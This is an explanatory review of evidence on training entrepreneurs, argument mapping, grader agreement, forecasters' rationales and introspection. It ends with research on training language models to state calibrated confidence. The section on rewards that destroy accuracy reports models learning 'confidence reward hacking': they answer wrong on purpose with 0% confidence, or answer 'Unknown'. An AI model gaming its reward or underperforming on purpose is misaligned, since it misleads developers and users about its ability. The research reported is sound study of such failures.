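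The difference between the two countries' results may also be smaller than it looks. The course's estimated effect on a combined measure of sales and profits was −0.08 in Jamaica at twelve months. In Togo, the estimated effect on a similar measure averaged +0.10 over two years. If both courses had worked equally well, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Soft Skills Training for Entrepreneurship and Workforce Development* (2025), a policy brief from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), compares several trials. A three-day version of Frese's course in Uganda increased sales and employment, but the trial included only about 100 owners. In Ethiopia, a 40-hour version had no detectable effect on the businesses of 2,000 women. IPA describes the results as consistently positive, but its table includes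 the Ethiopian trial and the Jamaican one, where the gains faded.

The Ethiopian trial included no follow-up visits, so its result fits the idea that the visits mattered in Togo. It also fits the suspicion that the course does less for women. But a different course in Ethiopia, also meant to build an entrepreneurial spirit, raised profits by 30% in a trial with 800 women. Its results seemed better when the trainers had business experience, so trainer quality may explain some of the differences between countries. To find out whether visits matter, researchers would have to give everyone in one place the same course and send trainers to visit a random half. The answer matters for budgets, because the course cost more than three times as much per person in Togo as in Jamaica.

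### What profits can show about initiative

A government or charity can use profits to judge whether a course is worth paying for, but they are a poor measure of initiative, partly because they vary so much. Before the Togo course, the standard deviation of monthly profits was about 1.6 times the average. With 500 owners in each group, the difference between two groups in a single survey would have a standard error of about 10% of average profits. A course that raised profits by 10% could easily seem to have done nothing or to have raised them by 20%. Repeated surveys reduce this problem, and the large swings between surveys in Togo show why they are necessary.

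Profits also depend on many things besides initiative. In the first two years in Togo, women's questionnaire scores for initiative rose about twice as much as men's, but women's and men's profits rose by the same amount. After seven years, women and men had similar gains in initiative, but the men's gain in profits was almost four times as large as the women's. The smaller gains in Togo's third survey came after a presidential election, when unrest forced many businesses to close or shorten their hours.

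Owners reported their own profits, and at the start of the Togo trial only 37% kept account books. The interviewers didn't present the survey as part of the training, so owners had less reason to exaggerate out of gratitude. Any gratitude should also have affected reports from both courses equally. But a course that teaches people to be bold might lead them to describe their businesses more boldly, and comparing it with a bookkeeping course can't rule that out.

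Questionnaires are even easier to influence. Someone who has spent 36 hours learning to act first knows how to respond to "I take initiative immediately even when others don't". Scores also had little room to rise, since owners started at 4.2 out of 5 in Togo and 6 out of 7 in Jamaica. Descriptions of actual changes are better evidence because the owner has to give a believable example. But the points don't depend on whether the change helped, so an owner who moved to a worse street would still earn two.

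In a more direct test, researchers would pose as customers a year after the course and ask for something the shop doesn't stock. They could record whether the owner offers to order it, suggests an alternative or simply says no. Some requests should be for things that aren't worth the trouble. If the researchers didn't know who had taken the course, the owners' gratitude or rehearsed answers wouldn't affect the result.

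## Teaching people to set out their reasons

People can learn to lay out an argument so that a reader can check it. First-year students at Princeton University who spent a semester drawing arguments as diagrams improved more on a reasoning test than similar students who didn't take the course, although they weren't randomly assigned to it. Recognising what actually influenced one's own judgement is a different skill, and there is very little direct evidence that it can be taught.

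People can give a reason that is easy to check and still leave out the real one, sometimes without knowing it. For example, a manager might truthfully write that a job applicant has too little payroll experience, but she might have overlooked the same lack of experience in someone from her old university. A writing course could help her explain herself more clearly, but it could not correct this kind of omission.

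### Drawing an argument

Argument mapping is a way of drawing the claims in a text as a tree, with the conclusion at the top. Suppose a letter to a council says: "The library should open on Sundays. Many residents work during all its present hours, and Sunday is the busiest day at the library in the next town. It would cost £20,000 a year in wages, though." A map of the letter might look like this:

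- The library should open on Sundays.
  - because
    - Many residents work during all the library's present hours.
    - (unstated) The library should be open when those residents can come.
  - because
    - Sunday is the busiest day at the library in the next town.
    - (unstated) People here would use a Sunday opening in the same way.
  - however
    - Sunday opening would cost £20,000 a year in wages.
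    - (unstated) The council can't spare £20,000.

Two claims belong under the same "because" if neither supports the conclusion without the other. Separate reasons each support it independently, so if a survey found that few residents work all those hours, the first reason would fail and the second would remain. The unstated claims are often the most useful part of the map. The next town's library may be busy on Sundays only because it stands beside a Sunday market, and a reader of the original letter could easily miss that the argument depends on this not being the case.

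In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Cullen, Fan and colleagues studied a 12-week seminar that taught this method to 105 Princeton students between 2013 and 2017. In a weekly three-hour class, students worked in twos and threes to map passages from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". They spent another five and a half hours a week on problem sets, which they revised after the instructors commented on them. The instructors rarely explained the readings and instead pointed out mistakes in the maps, such as splitting two linked premises into separate reasons or leaving out an important assumption.

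Before and after the course, the students took a Logical Reasoning section of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), whose passages and questions were very different from those in class. So did 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place.

| | Seminar | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before | 15.9 | 17.4 |
| Average gain | 2.6 | 0.5 |

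The seminar group's scores rose by 2.1 questions more than the comparison group's. Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), based on the spread in students' gains. Scores before the course varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 questions, and the effect is about half of that. The seminar students also started with lower scores, which left them more room to improve. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the advantage fell to 1.5 questions, a little over a third of the pre-course standard deviation, which is still a useful gain on an unfamiliar test.

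The essays come closer to testing whether students could set out reasons themselves. A grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a large introductory philosophy course, all on the same readings and topics. The seminar essays scored 6.7 out of 9 for structure, compared with 5.3 for the other essays, and 7.5 for understanding, compared with 5.8. The combined scores differed by 0.87 standard deviations, but with so few essays the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

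The university filled the seminar through its usual application process, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Students who win a place on a demanding course may be more determined than those who miss out, and they may try harder on a second test than volunteers who get $20 or nothing. The two groups had similar test scores and planned similar degrees, which makes a large difference in ability unlikely but is little evidence that they were equally motivated. The essay comparison is even weaker, because the researchers had no earlier essays to show whether the seminar students already wrote better. A lottery among applicants would have resolved most of these doubts, but Cullen and colleagues say the university's rules prevented random assignment.

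Even random assignment wouldn't have shown that the diagrams mattered. The comparison students had no equivalent training, so the gain could have come from ten hours a week of close reading with individual feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and were then running experiments that compared diagrams with the same analysis in prose. They also report that other recent courses in argument mapping produced only slight gains on the LSAT. They think real academic texts and detailed feedback made their course more effective. That is plausible, but differences between the students could also explain the larger gain. Nobody retested the students months later to see whether the gain lasted.

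### Whether graders agree

A single grader marked the Princeton essays, and another might have marked them differently. US intelligence agencies face the same problem with their analysts' reports. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required the agencies to adopt standards for good analysis. Under these standards, analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. A central office grades reports against the standards.

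Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the office's nine criteria. All the graders had studied the humanities at postgraduate level and had marked essays before. They spent two hours practising until they seemed to agree on how to apply the criteria, then worked separately. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

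$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between reports}}{\text{variance between reports} + \text{variance from graders and chance}}$$

For one grader the result was 0.37. In other words, only about a third of the variation in marks reflected differences between the reports, and the rest depended on who was marking or on chance. Averaging several graders' marks shrinks the second part of the denominator, so reliability rises:

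| Graders per report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend at least three graders per report. A supervisor who compares an analyst's report from before a course with one from after it, each marked by one person, will learn very little about that analyst. A study that compares the average marks of two large groups can use fewer graders, as long as they don't know who took the course.

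Even when graders agree, their marks may not reflect good reasoning. Graders complained that the criteria encouraged "box-ticking" and rewarded analysts for putting information under headings, even when they did it badly. An analyst who stated a probability without explaining it could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake could get a lower mark. Training people to meet such criteria could easily improve their marks without improving their thinking. These graders were new to the scale. Experienced graders might agree more, although real reports are also harder to judge. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that respected insiders shaped the agencies' norms without systematically testing whether those norms work.

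Comparing two explanations is easier than scoring one. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023), 218 online workers read pairs of written answers to the same problem and picked the better-argued one. When the answers differed in accuracy, the workers picked the more accurate one 62% of the time, and six experts who had taught logic picked it 74% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other on about 81% of pairs, and two online workers on 71%. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

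Some of this success may come from recognising the right answer instead of judging the reasoning. On a visual puzzle that 94% of teams solved, the online workers chose the more accurate answer 98% of the time. On a probability problem that only 7% solved, they chose it 52% of the time and the experts 44%, no better than chance. But they reached 74% on a document identification problem that only 17% of teams had solved. Readers can therefore sometimes, but not reliably, identify the better case on a hard question.

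### Explanations and accuracy in the forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters wrote explanations for many of their forecasts. In its fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles each explanation used. Chang and colleagues compared 6,714 of these explanations with the scores of the forecasts they accompanied. The table gives standardised scores, where lower is better.

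| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem | 88 | 1.04 |
| Any principle | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |

Forecasts were most accurate when people said they had used a comparison class and least accurate when they wrote post-mortems. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually write a post-mortem after a mistake. The low scores therefore don't show that post-mortems make forecasts worse. Forecasts that drew on other perspectives also did poorly, perhaps because people look for other views mainly when a question puzzles them.

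The same caution applies to the good result for comparison classes, because skilled forecasters may like using them and do well for other reasons. Forecasts whose explanations had no box ticked were slightly better than those with at least one ticked, so ticking a box was not in itself a sign of a better forecast.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) examined forecasters' written explanations rather than the answers they ticked. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the next three months, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017, which gives a starting point for a probability. The researchers trained a program to detect explanations of the second sort. They used other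 software to measure how far a writer weighed competing views, which they call dialectical complexity.

The table shows how strongly each feature was associated with accuracy among 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament and in 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project.

| Correlation with accuracy | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
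| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation did. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, so an employer couldn't pick out the good ones from their explanations alone.

Training changed the explanations only a little. Trained forecasters wrote about 16 more words than untrained ones, but in explanations of the same length, their score for comparison classes was only about 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Karvetski and colleagues call this a strong increase, which seems too generous. A statistical model using all the measured features distinguished trained from untrained forecasters' explanations only somewhat better than chance.

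In the fourth year, the project also judged some trained forecasters on how well their explanations followed CHAMPS KNOW, rather than on their accuracy. Those working alone wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for other trained forecasters, but forecast no better (0.00 against 0.01 on a standardised scale where higher is better). In teams, the averages were 73 and 54 words, and accuracy was again about the same (0.18 against 0.21). Karvetski and colleagues estimate a small benefit from this kind of accountability when they pool all four years, but judging by the fourth-year averages, people seem mostly to have learned to write more.

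Their data also include a rough check on people's accounts of their own thinking. Forecasters who often ticked "comparison classes" were only somewhat more likely to mention any in their text (a correlation of 0.29), and the text predicted accuracy better than the ticks did. This is weak evidence that the ticks were wrong, because the program agreed only moderately with human readers and a forecaster could have thought about past cases without writing them down.

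### Knowing one's real reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often misreport the causes of their choices. In their best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

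Their claim was narrower than many later accounts suggest. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they accepted that people know what they are feeling and attending to, and doubted only that people know why. Their interpretation of the stockings result is also open to dispute, because a shopper who looks from left to right and says the last pair felt softest may be describing her experience correctly, even if the order affected how the stockings felt.

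Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People often take shortcuts when choosing, such as looking at only one feature of each option. Many early studies assumed that everyone weighs up every feature, and compared people's reports with that model, so someone who accurately reported a shortcut would have seemed to lack self-knowledge.

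Their own experiments allowed for shortcuts. People made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the weights that best fitted the choices. For example, if one home scores 9 for size and 3 for quiet, and another scores 4 and 8, a person who gives size a weight of 0.7 and quiet 0.3 values the homes at 7.2 and 5.2 and chooses the first. With the weights reversed, she values them at 4.8 and 6.8 and chooses the second. The researchers can then compare the weights that best fit all 100 choices with how much she says each feature mattered.

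Other people saw all of someone's choices and earned a bonus for guessing the weights behind them. If these observers had been as accurate as the choosers, the choosers might just have been inferring their weights from their own behaviour. The table gives the average correlation between the stated weights and the weights that fitted the choices.

| | Person who chose | Paid observer |
|---|---|---|
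| Homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

The choosers clearly knew something the observers didn't. They also did much better than 147 decision researchers had predicted (an average correlation of 0.44 for homes). People found it harder to say how they had combined the features. Only 35% in the first homes study and 47% in the film study described their method entirely correctly, although guessing would have given about 17%.

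These results don't refute Nisbett and Wilson. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the questionnaire listed every feature that varied. The shoppers had no such list, and neither does a manager who favours applicants from her old university. People may be good at saying how much size mattered compared with traffic, but still miss an influence that never occurred to them. Other evidence suggests people are most easily misled about a choice when they had little preference. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, researchers used brain activity to estimate which of two images a person had chosen to attend to. They gave false feedback on a quarter of trials. When the signs of a preference were weak, people could confidently report the wrong image.

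Little is known about whether practice makes such reports more accurate. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), Adam Morris, who also led the experiments on homes and films, argues that people miss some of their own mental processes only because they aren't paying attention to them. If so, training attention should help. Cognitive behavioural therapists already assume this when they teach patients to notice automatic thoughts. But Morris finds very little direct evidence that such training works, and patients' own reports of greater insight can't settle the matter, because they may only have learned to describe their thoughts in their therapist's terms.

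The homes task could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give a random half of participants feedback on their stated weights, then see whether that half reported more accurately how they had chosen films. They would also need to vary something the questionnaire doesn't mention, such as which option appears on the left, and ask an open question about what influenced the choice. Existing studies of experience are less informative. *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy* links more meditation with more accurate reports, but people who already notice a lot about their own minds may be more likely to take up meditation and keep at it.

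## Training language models to state their confidence

Language models can learn to state their confidence much more accurately. In one experiment, expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with a reward based on the Brier score, with almost no loss of accuracy in the answers themselves. On unfamiliar tasks, the error was still 0.21. Much of the improvement comes from stating lower confidence for all answers, though some models have also become better at identifying which of their answers are doubtful.

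### Why ordinary rewards teach guessing

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. When the correct answer is known, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Under that rule, a guess can only raise the score. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a stranger's birthday right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with a school exam that takes off no marks for wrong answers. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

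Most of the tests that developers use to compare models penalise them for admitting doubt. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on most leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few tests for false statements won't change much unless the main tests stop penalising doubt.

Better training data wouldn't remove the need to express doubt, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

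An exam can discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Kalai's group proposed. The examiner announces a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 marks. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it does better to abstain. With an 80% chance it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

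### Adding the Brier score to the reward

An abstention reveals only that confidence is below the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a number instead. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, then discusses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

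$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the honest number earns the most, namely $p^2$. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
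|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 |

The $p^2$ also rewards the model for answering well. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that nonsense earns 0. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states that chance honestly, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right.

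The model does not need to be told what $p$ is. Each answer is either right or wrong, but over thousands of questions the model earns the most reward by stating 30% confidence for the kind of answer that is right three times in ten.

This reward is closely related to the exam with a threshold. A stated confidence of $q$ can be treated as an instruction to answer if the threshold is below $q$ and abstain otherwise. If the examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$, which makes low thresholds more likely, the average mark equals the reward above. Tan and colleagues prove that any smooth reward that favours both honest confidence and right answers is a mixture of such exams, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

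### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

For comparison, they trained the same starting model with the ordinary reward. They also trained a separate predictor of the same size to estimate whether each of the resulting model's answers was right. They tested all the models on six unfamiliar sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

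They measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
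| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **New tasks** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate predictor | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

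The ordinarily trained model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty on every answer. Its calibration error was lower than before training only because it got more answers right. On the new tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration error rose.

The Brier reward did much better, and it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. On the new tasks, stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average, so a user couldn't trust those numbers as stated.

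The separate predictor nearly matched the Brier reward on familiar questions but fell behind on new ones, and it requires running two large models. It did better in another experiment, where Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. On familiar mathematics, it had the same calibration error as the Brier reward (0.10) and was better at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

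Most of the gain in calibration came from the Brier reward, and little from the written discussion of uncertainty. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier reward to skip the discussion, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. A developer who wants short answers can therefore leave out the discussion and keep much of the benefit.

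### Rewards that destroy accuracy

Small changes to the reward can ruin the model. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model above, with a range of rewards and looked for what they call confidence reward hacking. This is when a model gives wrong answers on purpose because accurately stating 0% confidence in them receives a higher reward than an uncertain attempt at the right answer.

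We can predict the danger with the same kind of calculation as before. For every reward in the table, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to 0% gets about 0. The second column gives the average reward for an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success. If that average is negative, the model gets a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose. The other columns show accuracy after training on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

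| Reward | Honest 30% attempt | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.30 | 32% | 53% | 21% |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 0.09 | 31% | 51% | 20% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Right answers minus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | −0.61 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
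| Hybrid of Brier and logarithmic scores | 0.05 | 32% | 33% | 19% |

The results largely match the theory. Models trained on a scoring rule alone learned to get everything wrong, although both rules are proper. With a doubled Brier penalty, a model scores better by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the threshold is about 65%. Even the problems labeled easy in DeepMath were hard enough to favor giving up, and some models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

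However, a sound incentive doesn't guarantee a good result. The hybrid reward in the last row passes the mathematical test, but accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems dropped from 53% to 33%. Training may not find the strategy that provably earns the most reward. Conversely, doubling the Brier penalty did no visible harm on BigMath, so a developer who tried a risky reward on one set of questions could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

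Rewards that favour the true probability can still penalise some mistakes more than others. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models tended to make the kind of error that was penalised less. A developer of a medical model could use this to make the remaining errors lean towards caution.

### Betting, tokens and confidence in the reasoning

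The logarithmic score can work if training does not change the model's answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats stated confidence as a bet. Its reward is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. A model that states 90% confidence gets −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. Stating 99% raises the reward for a right answer to −0.01 but lowers the reward for a wrong one to −4.61.

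The model first writes its answer. The researchers then hold that answer fixed and reward only the confidence the model states afterward, so training gives the model no reason to write a bad answer to earn a higher reward for its confidence. In Tan and colleagues' setup, the same reward shaped both the answer and the confidence, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on trivia questions, using a confidence scale from 0 to 10. Before training, its calibration error was 0.35 and its AUROC was 0.59. They report that calibration improved substantially, including on kinds of questions that the model hadn't trained on. The method doesn't change the model's answers, so it suits a model that is already good enough at its task, but it can't also teach the model to solve harder problems.

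Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, found a way to avoid trial and error. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. Instead of waiting to see which one comes out, ConfTuner calculates the average Brier score over all 101 levels from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{tokenised Brier score} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of writing $i$%, and $z$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "50%". The score is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Training lowers the score by shifting probability towards lower percentages. Over many questions, the score is lowest when the model always writes the level closest to its true chance of being right.

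This training takes very little compute. ConfTuner used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors, compared with two hours for an earlier method that needed 100 sample answers to each question. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Mistral's Ministral model. It fell only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model, so a large improvement in one model doesn't guarantee the same in another.

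The skill also carried over from percentages to words. Li and colleagues trained their models to state confidence as a percentage, then asked them to rate it "high", "medium" or "low". The Llama model's average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the same model without the training. This suggests that the model had learned more than to write smaller numbers.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer ($c_a$) and in the reasoning behind it ($c_r$). They subtract a further penalty from Damani and colleagues' reward. When the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$, which discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to $c_r^2$.

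Together, these penalties encourage the model to understate its confidence slightly. If both had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would maximise its reward by stating 40%. Understating confidence reduces calibration error wherever models are overconfident, even if they don't get better at judging individual answers. When Lee and Lee tested the penalties separately on new tasks, the one for wrong answers lowered calibration error from 0.20 to 0.15, but AUROC went from 0.54 to 0.53.

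### Does the model learn which answers are doubtful?

A model can become better calibrated just by stating lower confidence, as Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts seem to have done. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 62% confidence would have scored 0.235, achieving about five-sixths of the improvement without distinguishing answers more likely to be right from those less likely.

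The remaining sixth is real discrimination, as the AUROC of 0.69 confirms. But the HotpotQA questions gave the model an unusually clear clue, because it could notice that a necessary paragraph was missing. New tasks are a harder test, so the table compares models' results on tasks they hadn't trained on, before and after calibration training. It includes results from Lee and Lee, who repeated Damani and colleagues' method on three models. The ConfTuner figures are averages over its four unfamiliar question sets.

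| Method and training questions | Starting model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Brier reward, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Brier reward repeated, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Brier reward repeated, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Brier reward repeated, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
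| Brier reward repeated, mathematics | Llama-8B | 0.44 → 0.28 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| RL-ARC, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| RL-ARC, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| RL-ARC, mathematics | Llama-8B | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
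| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Ministral-8B | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Training reduced calibration error every time, but discrimination sometimes barely changed. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B, which Lee and Lee trained on mathematics. With the Brier reward, its calibration error on new tasks fell by more than half, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5, the level of chance. Its Brier score on those tasks was 0.28 with the Brier reward and 0.26 with RL-ARC, both worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50% confidence.

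Damani and colleagues' AUROC of 0.68 on new tasks is much better than the 0.57 in the repeat. The two tests used different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the higher figure may be unusually favourable. ConfTuner's gains of 0.08 to 0.13 on three different models are better evidence that discrimination can carry over, though even these gains are modest. An AUROC of 0.66 means the model gives a wrong answer more confidence than a right one about a third of the time, counting ties as half.

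Part of the gain may also come from using a wider range of confidence scores. A model that gives almost every answer 100% confidence has an AUROC near 0.5, even if it has some internal signal of uncertainty, because most pairs of answers have the same score. Training that spreads out the scores would make the signal visible without making it more accurate.

There is good evidence that such signs exist before calibration training. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the ordinarily trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, but the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than any of the trained methods. Bani-Harouni and colleagues asked a Llama model without calibration training each trivia question several times, and found that agreement among its answers had an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 0.11. Calibration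 training may thus mostly teach a model to put into words what an engineer could already measure. That is still useful to someone who sees only the text and doesn't want to pay for ten answers to each question.

Calibration training can also prevent ordinary training from making a model's confidence estimates worse. In Lee and Lee's experiments, ordinary training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC on new tasks from 0.65 to 0.55, while training with the Brier reward left it at 0.66. That is about the same as the starting model, but clearly better than the result of ordinary training, which is what developers usually do.

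### What it costs in right answers

The loss of accuracy is usually, but not always, small. When Lee and Lee repeated training with the Brier reward, accuracy on familiar mathematics was 0.6 points lower than after ordinary training for Qwen3-8B, 2 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points lower for the Llama model. RL-ARC reduced these losses to between 0.3 and 2.8 points, which supports the method more strongly than its calibration scores do.

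On new tasks, the comparison can reverse. Ordinary training on mathematics reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 47%, and training with the Brier reward avoided nearly all of that loss. Accuracy was lowest when Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis and then trained it on mathematics with the Brier reward. Judged by calibration alone, this version would have seemed the best, since it had their lowest calibration error on new tasks after mathematics training (0.18), but it answered only 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% before any training.

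Better confidence ratings can help recover some accuracy in use. Li and colleagues had a Llama model answer questions and passed the answers it was least sure of to GPT-4o, a larger model. With the same number of answers passed on, accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher using ConfTuner's confidence ratings than using the original model's. Damani and colleagues collected several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence worked better than a simple majority vote.

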